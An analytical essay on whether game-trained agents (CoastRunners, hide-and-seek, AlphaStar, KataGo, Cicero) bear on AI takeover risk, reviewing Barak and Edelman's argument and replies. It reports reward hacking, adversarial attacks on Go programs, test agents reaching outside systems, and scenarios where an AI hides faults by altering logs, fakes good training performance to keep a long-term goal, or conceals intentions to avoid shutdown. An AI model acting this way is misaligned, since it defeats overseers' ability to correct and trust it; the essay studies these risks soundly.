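In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming this would make it finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as reward shaping that changed which behaviour was best.

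In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a stranger example in Q*bert, an Atari game about jumping between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which learns from scores, as reinforcement learning does, but does not work out which actions led to the score. It makes 798 slightly altered copies of a network, has each one play, and combines the changes from the 50 best. In one of three training runs, the resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million.

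Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. The trick was also unreliable, because the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with different starting conditions. Another Q*bert agent learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to replace the lost life, so it could keep repeating the move.

Box surfing is the best evidence of strategic ability among these examples because it served the goal the designers intended and overcame a defence that an opponent had built. The boat merely found a place where it could score points by driving in circles, and the Q*bert agent probably had no representation of the bug it was exploiting, since neither its training nor its score required one.

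### Invention or search

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* called the result invention. Surfing was new to the seekers' designers, and nobody had shown the seekers how to do it. A sceptic would call it search, because the simulator already allowed surfing and the agents only had to try enough combinations. But that objection would also rule out human inventions, since everything people have invented was already possible under the laws of physics.

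The objection is stronger when it concerns the conditions of the search. The seekers already had every command they needed to surf, but they took 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps, to find the right combination. They could also fail millions of times without consequence. Halpern and colleagues' theorem allows for such a discovery, because random variation keeps giving the agent new chances to find the combination. The supply of new combinations was also limited. Baker and colleagues describe the strategy space as "inherently bounded" and unlikely to yield more than the six strategies.

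The researchers also tested whether the agents could apply what they had learned to other tasks. In one test, the agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder using the familiar boxes and commands. Agents that had learned to build shelters in hide-and-seek reached the same final performance as agents starting from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly. A person who understood what boxes can be used for would have had a head start. The training seems to have taught the agents how to build shelters in hide-and-seek, but very little about building in general. That was enough to win the game, but it is less than people usually mean by invention.

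These experiments show that agents trained in closed games can use means their designers did not foresee. They do not show that the same training would discover new means in the open world, where trials are expensive and many failures are permanent.

### Language models and code

A language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a list of perhaps 100,000. The list is fixed, like a game's list of commands, but the tokens can spell out a business plan, a letter or a computer program. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that every proof technique in mathematics can in principle be described in English, so a search for new techniques is also a search through English texts.

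There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a random search would practically never find a useful one. A pretrained model starts from what people have already written, so it does not need millions of failures to learn that a company can own property or that an advertisement can attract staff.

Here the model resembles an agent that has taken advice. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes an agent that learned about missing parts of its problem from an expert and found optimal policies in problems with about a million states. An earlier method, which relied on random exploration to reveal new actions, had been applied to a problem with about 1,000 states. The problems differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the common experience that being told about an option is much quicker than discovering it.

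Human text mostly describes means that people have already found, and anyone who wants to block those means can read the same text. A model that could only repeat them would still have a fixed list, though a very long one. But models can also combine them, and developers can train models further by trial and error. The hide-and-seek agents discovered surfing even though they started with no knowledge of boxes, so it isn't safe to assume that an agent that starts with extensive knowledge would find fewer combinations.

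Models that write code can also create commands for themselves, as the Minecraft agents did for jobs that the original commands did not cover on their own. In their survey of AI for games, Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 made the first version of a browser-based shooting game from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. Here the model was producing an environment, not just acting in one, though this is a single case reported by the model's own developer.

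Luo and colleagues also find that broad pretraining lets agents use more kinds of interface, but that each game still supplies the structure. The Minecraft agents' programs, however inventive, could affect the game only in ways its software allowed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that in 2026, agents they were testing acted on real computer systems outside their intended environment. This could not have happened with OpenAI Five, whose outputs worked only as actions in Dota 2. An agent that writes code can produce commands that other computers can run, so its environment is closed only if the barriers around it work. That depends on the software and its connections, which the test's designers can misjudge.

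A failed barrier also limits what a reset can undo. Restarting a game of hide-and-seek puts every box back in its place, so the agents can repeat a mistake without lasting harm. Restarting a test restores the environment its designers built, but it does not undo a change to somebody else's computer. These incidents do not show that the agents could take over a society, which would require far more than acting on an outside system. But a sceptic who discounts what such an agent did because its environment was closed needs to check first that the environment really was closed.

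## Opponents who adapt

In hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to surf on boxes because the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. Self-play creates this pressure automatically, since each side's improvement gives the other a new problem. But in self-play an agent plays against copies of itself, which follow the same rules and tend to make the same mistakes. People resisting a takeover would think differently from the agent, and they could study it and change their tactics.

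### When an equilibrium is safe

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. Against a player who does this, any strategy breaks even on average.

The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. An opponent cannot gain by departing from the equilibrium, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who keeps to the equilibrium cannot lose when the opponent departs from it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play algorithms converge to such an equilibrium, given enough computing power and memory. The paper counts Dota 2 as a two-player game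 because teammates share all their information.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not fully exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who switched to paper would win every round. Switching is risky because the opponent may be playing rock to lure the player into it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learned to profit from weak play, partly by training against deliberately flawed opponents. Those opponents never changed their strategies, but a person might play badly for a few hands to set a trap.

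The guarantee fails when players share an interest. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each has to keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
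| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers are in equilibrium if they both keep left or both keep right. Copies of one agent might learn to keep left, score 1 in every training game, and then score 0 against people who keep right. More self-play would not help, because the agent already gets the highest possible score against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since agents that invented their own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

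With three players, the guarantee fails even when the payoffs add up to zero, because two players can ally against the third. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each name one of the others, and any two who name each other take one point each from the third. The rules treat all three players alike, but if Ann and Bob name each other, Carol loses two points whatever she does.

Self-play can still work without a guarantee. For example, it has produced strong play in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Even in Go, where the guarantee applies, the game is too large for anyone to compute the equilibrium, so an agent trained this way may have weaknesses that its copies never exploit.

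### AlphaStar's league

Ordinary self-play can also go round in circles. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, forgetting at each stage how to beat the strategies it has left behind. StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in this way, so DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a "league" of agents with different jobs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds:

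- Main agents tried to beat everyone in the league, including past versions of its members, and met the opponents they found hardest more often.
- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind periodically reset them to a network that imitated human play, so they would look for new weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, a player with that lead would win about 84 per cent of games.

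The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the game's official server. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how well it would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

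A league covers only the strategies that its exploiters can find, and finding them takes a lot of training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league and needed more than ten days for a single round of exploiter training. With shorter rounds, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent. AlphaStar also owed some of its range of strategies to human games, which DeepMind supplied as prior knowledge. DeepMind thought that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without such knowledge.

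### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota agent, so it let the public play against OpenAI Five to find out whether the new agent had the same weakness. OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 games, to 29 different teams.

The agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent, even excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before the match proper had begun.

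The public had little time to adapt, however. Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams, which played an average of 2.3 games each. One team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won just once. If there was a trick that any competent team could use, it did not spread in four days. The team with ten wins may have found a weakness, or it may have been very good.

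### Beating a superhuman Go program

A more thorough search for weaknesses began in 2022 with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move, much like AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary from random play against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see its parameters.

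The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute.

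The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million lines per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

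The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

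### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The new versions learned to beat the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against one of these versions when that version searched 4,096 lines per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence:

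| Defence | Attack | Lines searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
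| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then finds that a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 lines per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 version lost 65 per cent of games at 4,096 lines but only 27 per cent at 65,536. But most successful attacks were still variations on the ring, and a person can explain to a novice how to avoid it. KataGo learned to handle the variations it had trained on but did not learn what they had in common.

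Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that misjudges rings plays against copies that misjudge them too, so its opponents don't exploit the mistake. The researchers suggest that training against more varied opponents might help.

Researchers have also looked for ways to find such weaknesses that take less effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a trained agent plays badly and does not require training an adversary first.

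### What a weakness is worth

Suppose an agent meets opponent j with probability pⱼ and beats that opponent with probability wⱼ. Two measures of its strength are then

average win rate = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …

worst-case win rate = the smallest wⱼ

A tournament measures an agent's average win rate. KataGo wins nearly all its games against people, but one known adversary beat it 97.3 per cent of the time when KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move, so its worst-case win rate at that setting was at most 2.7 per cent. Superhuman average strength therefore does not imply robustness. The worst case matters more when opponents can study the agent before choosing how to resist.

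But an agent can succeed without being unbeatable. Some human strategists have won wars despite their blind spots. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo after its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their own work in 2022. A plan that needed only a year or two might have succeeded before anyone discovered the weaknesses.

Some agents have also performed well against people who had time to adapt. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that an expert could not exploit its agent even in repeated games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a self-play agent came first in all ten weekly standings on an online strategy game's ladder of 14,616 players, and had a significant lead over each of the two strongest humans. These are better tests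 of adaptation than two or three games of Dota, although human opponents may still miss weaknesses that a purpose-built adversary would find.

The attack on KataGo also depended on favourable conditions. The researchers had a fixed copy of the system, could play it as often as they liked, and lost nothing when an attack failed. A company that has trained a dangerous agent could arrange much the same conditions before releasing it, but people who first encountered the agent during a takeover attempt could not. If the agent also learned from each encounter, it might correct a weakness soon after they found it.

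### Negotiation in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than Go or Dota 2 is. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls a majority wins. One player's army can support another's attack, so players need allies. Before each turn, they negotiate in private and can promise anything. They then all move at once and don't have to keep their promises, so they have good reason to distrust their allies.

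Researchers first worked on a version without messages. DORA, the self-play agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), became superhuman at a two-player form of the game without any human data. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent among six agents modelled on human play did no better than average, while one human-like agent among six copies of DORA lost badly. Like the drivers who keep to different sides of the road, each kind of agent did well among its own kind.

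Bakhtin and colleagues solved much of this problem by keeping self-play close to human habits. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximised

expected reward − λ × distance from a policy that imitates people

where λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to human conventions. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

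*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a system that also had to negotiate with other players. Cicero used the board and the other players' messages to predict what they would do, then chose a plan for itself and a possible partner. A language model turned the plan into messages, and filters removed those that made no sense or gave too much away. The planning part learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. The language model learned from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages.

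In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human average. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. This result supports the claim that an AI program can succeed where it needs the cooperation of people who may betray it. It gives less support to the claim that self-play alone could produce such a program, because Cicero depended heavily on records of human games.

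Cicero's success may also owe more to tactics than to persuasion. Experts judged 93 per cent of its messages, before filtering, to be consistent with its plan, but only 37 per cent to be particularly high quality. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games, but found that people were still better at communication and persuasion.

Newer language models have learned from far more human text than Cicero did, so they start with many of the conventions that DORA lacked. The four Gemini agents that finished Minecraft in 2026 divided up the work in ordinary language, but they were copies of one model and shared a single goal. The models that played Chinese chess did face an opponent, but it had nothing to gain from cooperating. Neither game required a model to bargain with a rival whose interests partly matched its own.

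### Opponents who can change the game

Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy could lie to it, but they could not add an eighth player or change the board. In the open world, a government can outlaw what an agent is doing, a bank can freeze its accounts, and a threatened company can ask the police or a foreign state for help.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a limited form of this by letting an adversary remove some of an agent's legal actions during a game. The agents had learned by self-play, mostly in simplified versions of poker. Removing carefully chosen actions hurt them 2.2 times as much as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Continued training did not help them recover. The games and agents were small, and a more capable agent might find another way to reach its goal. But the experiment shows that self-play under fixed rules can leave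 an agent badly prepared for an opponent who interferes with its options.

Opponents in the open world can also stop the contest. When a human team quit a match against OpenAI Five, the rules gave the agent the win. People would defeat an AI's takeover attempt by shutting down the computers it was running on, provided they acted in time and no copies were running elsewhere. An agent might prevent this by hiding its intentions or persuading enough people that they needed it. OpenAI Five had no reason to learn either skill, because its opponents could not win a match by switching it off.

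## Whether planning further ahead pays in an unpredictable world

The open world is hard to predict because some people can change its rules and millions of others act in it for their own reasons. A sceptic can argue that, although training may well produce agents that plan years ahead, their plans will do no better than simple ones if nobody, however intelligent, can foresee events that far ahead. This claim is broader than the objections about rules, rewards and opponents because it would apply to any agent, whatever its training.

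Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay that the two computer scientists published in 2022, sets out the case in detail. They expect AI to overtake people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody could build an AI able to plan over years. Their reasoning then goes as follows:

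1. Prediction errors grow with distance into the future, until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. Long-term strategy depends on predicting what one's actions will lead to, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns there.
3. People resisting a takeover will have AI tools too. The AI would have to beat people aided by short-term AI, which is harder than beating people as they are now.
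4. An AI's edge over people is largest in short tasks whose results someone can judge on their own merits, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. Short-term tools can do this work for people, so an AI with long-term goals would have no overwhelming advantage.

In this scheme, winning a game of chess is a short-term goal and raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one. Barak and Edelman can therefore accept all of AlphaZero's results without changing their view of an AI takeover.

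Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors can follow the reasoning and check whether the share rises. An AI chief executive might instead find a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which works only because the player has a strong answer to every possible reply. The only explanation for the strategy would be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so the directors would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would succeed in business, where unforeseen events make these trees much less useful.

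### How much further a better forecaster sees

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Barak and Edelman use the word loosely, for any system in which this sensitivity puts a limit on prediction. Suppose a forecaster starts with an error e₀ in measuring the present, and the error doubles every period d. After time t the error is

e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches L, it lasts for

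t = d × log₂(L / e₀)

Making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast horizon by d × log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling periods. Extending it by another ten requires a further thousandfold reduction, so improvements in accuracy have diminishing returns.

How severe the limit is depends on d:

| Errors double every | Extra foresight from a thousandfold smaller error | Improvement needed to see one year further |
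|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 days | About 10¹¹⁰ times |
| Week | 10 weeks | 4.5 million billion times |
| Month | 10 months | 4,096 times |
| Year | 10 years | 2 times |

If errors about politics double every week, no amount of intelligence will produce a useful five-year forecast, but if they double every year, a moderately better forecaster can predict years further ahead. Barak and Edelman don't estimate how quickly errors double in any social system, and the rate surely differs from one quantity to another. A country's population in five years is much easier to predict than the price of a share next month. One commenter on the essay pointed out that astronomers can predict the sun's remaining life to within a billion years or so.

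The same commenter noted that a little extra foresight can decide a contest. An army that can forecast the weather one day further than its enemy may gain a great deal, and in the formula above, a forecaster only has to halve the error to see one doubling period further. So even if each improvement in forecasting adds less foresight than the last, its effect on who wins need not shrink too.

Barak and Edelman's main example of prediction is the weather. A chart they take from a Quora answer shows that forecasts have become much more accurate over the years, but that their accuracy still falls quickly the further ahead they go. A second chart shows that computer-intensive models are worth using for forecasts of days to weeks. This evidence fits the first step of their argument well. However, the improvement over the years also shows that better methods kept producing gains within that range,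 and a strategist, unlike a meteorologist, can influence events as well as predict them.

### AI systems as forecasters

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the first step more directly because it concerns politics, business and disease. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems predict the same events. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants in summer 2025, the first AI to reach the top ten. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

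The questions in the 2026 contest all had answers by September. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives as examples whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a certain ship, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost. The organisers scored entrants on how far their forecasts were from the right answers.

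A high place in the Cup is less impressive than it sounds, because most entrants are amateurs and some answer only a handful of questions. Scores in the 2025 contest also included points for "coverage", which a Metaculus engineer considered an unfair advantage for machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

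Tests against selected experts are more informative. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the best language model on the leaderboard of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. The gap is about the same as between always giving 68 per cent and always giving 72 per cent to whatever then happened.

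In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals were still ahead of AI that spring, when they competed against 173 bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable". This is a weaker claim than equal skill, because a test with too few questions would also fail to tell unequal forecasters apart.

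These results refute any claim that machines cannot predict events in the open world at all. They do little to weaken the view of Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to excel at short tasks with clear results, because answering a question that resolves within months is such a task. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters work on questions that are too hard for simple rules but not impossible to answer. Most of the Cup's questions are of this kind.

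Testing the first step of the argument requires measuring how the advantage of skill changes as forecasts reach further ahead. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably at 300 days as regular forecasters could at 60. Skill therefore still helps a good deal ten months ahead. Whether it helps five or ten years ahead is still an open question, and new AI systems can't settle it soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one such system that spent five minutes on whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds by 2040 and gave a probability of 7 per cent, an answer nobody will be able to score for 14 years.

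As a partial substitute for waiting to see whether forecasts come true, developers give a system only the information available at some past date, ask it about events since then, and rerun the same questions with different instructions. This is something like AlphaZero's ability to return to an earlier position. But a forecast can't change events that have already happened, so the method covers predicting events but not influencing them.

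A planner needs to know what will happen if it takes a certain action. Conditional questions like this are harder, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier. Experts there thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose shops tend to cut prices when demand is already falling. A forecaster may be right that a shop's sales will probably be low if it cuts prices, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that price cuts reduce sales, because falling demand led to both the cuts and the low sales.

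### Aptitude scores of people who lead

Barak and Edelman's other evidence concerns people. If intelligence helped greatly with long-term decisions, they argue, the people who make such decisions should be exceptionally intelligent. They quote the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, by later occupation. These are some of their figures, in standard deviations above the average for all men tested:

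| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large companies on intelligence tests, though the executives earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that processing information quickly, which they expect to be AI's main advantage, matters less for long-term decisions than for medicine or law. They add that companies pay chief executives so much that the companies would surely hire more intelligent ones if intelligence made a difference.

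Among the chief executives in the table, however, the average score rises with company size. One commenter cited research on the same Swedish data that found a steady but not very large relationship between cognitive ability and both company assets and pay.

Several people who replied to Barak and Edelman on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection. Leaders need charm, luck, experience and good judgment of people as well as intelligence, and the few who have enough of everything will rarely be the most intelligent. In a simple model of this, boards choose the top 0.1% of candidates on an overall score that has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability. Those chosen average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the overall score, so their cognitive ability averages 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large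 companies, yet the model has no diminishing returns, because each extra point of intelligence helps a candidate as much as the one before.

The Swedish scores therefore can't show whether the returns diminish, but they do count against the idea that intelligence is nearly all that matters in a leader. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest part of the essay. He added that even if more intelligent chief executives performed better, short-term AI tools might provide the same benefit. Barak also acknowledged that nobody can rule out a sudden change far above the human range, though he saw no evidence for one.

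### Growth and repeated correction

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems settle into a stationary distribution, a fixed pattern of how often each state occurs. Information about the present eventually becomes useless for predicting such a system, which is why a forecast for a day six months away can't do much better than the usual weather for the season. Wealth and technology have no usual level to return to. They have grown for a long time, and Kosoy argued they are still far from any physical ceiling, which leaves room for a better long-term planner to pull ahead.

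Barak answered that one can separate a trend from the noise, that a fairly simple rule predicts the trend about as well as anything can, and that complex rules are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy found this too vague to accept. She also argued that the state a fast process settles into helps steer slower processes, so a planner can work back from the slow processes it wants to influence to what it should do now.

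Suppose two companies start at the same size, one grows 2 percentage points a year faster on average, and chance shifts their relative size by about 20 per cent a year in either direction. After t years the faster company's average lead is about 0.02t, while the typical effect of chance is 0.2√t, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The faster company therefore has a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after one year, 69 per cent after 25 years and 84 per cent after a century. It gets easier to predict which company will be ahead over longer periods, even though the size of each is harder to predict.

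Kosoy is therefore right that unpredictability does not wipe out a lasting advantage. But the faster company only has to do slightly better each year, which doesn't take a hundred-year plan, and people with good AI tools might manage that too.

An agent can also reach a distant goal without predicting the path to it, by correcting its course as it goes. A driver can cross a continent this way without knowing where the traffic will be. In the earlier chaotic system, where errors double every period, an uncorrected error grows about a millionfold in 20 periods. But if the agent measures the deviation at the end of every period and corrects all of it except for a measurement error e, the deviation never exceeds 2e, however long the process lasts. The agent never has to look more than one period ahead.

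One commenter described an agent that writes a long-term plan, carries out only the first step, then plans again. Barak similarly predicted that a self-driving car would one day travel from New York to Los Angeles by breaking the trip into many small ones, and that its developers would not train it by rewarding it only on arrival. More generally, he expected AI that works on its own for long periods to consist of parts that each make progress a person can understand. The agents that finished Minecraft in 2026 fit this description fairly well, since they wrote short programs and kept notes on what was left to do.

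OpenAI Five also seems to have steered its matches more than it predicted them. Its reward horizon was only minutes long, so its wins don't show that it foresaw how whole matches would unfold.

An agent can steer back on course only if it notices its error, still has the means to correct it, and survives until it does. An agent planning a takeover might not notice growing suspicion, and other people would be trying to push it off course. Repeated correction therefore helps with the unpredictability of distant events, but it doesn't solve the problems of missing feedback and having only one attempt.

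### People with AI tools

The third step of Barak and Edelman's argument, that people will have AI tools of their own, has to hold even if the first two fail. One commenter doubted that people would add anything by working with such tools. The commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos could read about 1,000 pages of reports in a day, and that an AI running Amazon could take in some 30 million times as much information, including records of what individual customers did. Short-term tools could summarise all this for a human chief executive, but the summaries may leave out connections that a single mind would notice, and if the tools make every decision between them, the human's role is only formal.

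In chess, the advantage of teaming people with programs may not have lasted. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that such teams regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for these teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer help. Barak and Edelman would reply that chess is a short-term task, the kind they expect machines to win.

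They also answered that voters and boards choose leaders partly because they trust them to share their interests, not only for their skill. An AI that was only slightly better than a human leader would probably not get the job, and people would cooperate with it less readily. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human, or offer someone money and status to act as its public face.

Another weakness is the assumption that the tools will stay on the human side. A commenter named Paul agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably suit AI best, but argued that the AIs defending people might join the attackers if that got both what they wanted. When Edelman asked whether this meant the defending AIs also had long-term goals, Paul said it did.

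### How short tasks might produce long-term aims

Barak and Edelman think that training on short tasks will normally produce systems that optimize only for short tasks. They illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word of human text. A model that maximized its total score over a long passage of its own writing could begin by repeating "blah". The first few repetitions would be bad predictions, but after ten or so, each further "blah" would be almost certain. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training scored one prediction at a time.

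Paul described two ways long-term aims could still arise. In the first, a company rewards an AI for code that appears to work in the hour after its release. The AI learns to hide faults by altering logs or suppressing complaints. The company discovers some of these tricks weeks later and trains the AI not to repeat them. The AI may learn not to cheat, or it may learn only to avoid getting caught. If it learns only to avoid getting caught, it has a reason to care about what happens weeks after its task. Paul's rough guess was a 40 per cent chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using similar methods.

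Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore a danger that was hurting their own business, because some cheating would be discovered and the AI's users would suffer much of the harm. Barak expected companies to divide the work among separate AIs that write, test and evaluate code, each with its own concrete measure of success. Paul doubted that people could referee disputes between such AIs once the AIs knew much more about the subject than people did.

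In the second way, an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. If it understands that training will change it when it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well for the time being, whatever the goal is. Its scores then look the same as those of an AI that only wants a high score, so training has no obvious way to favour the AI without the long-term goal. Paul gave this a 25 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem that simple measures would not fix. Edelman thought it possible but speculative. He argued that an AI with the right short-term goal should learn faster, because it doesn't have to work out in each task why doing well serves a distant aim. He also pointed out that people would still have AIs with short-term goals to use as tools unless this happened to nearly all capable AIs.

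The probabilities are guesses, and the exchange is about what an AI would want, which is a separate question from how well it could plan ahead. Paul said that neither of his mechanisms requires superhuman long-term planning. An AI could want something far in the future and still be no better than people at planning how to get it.

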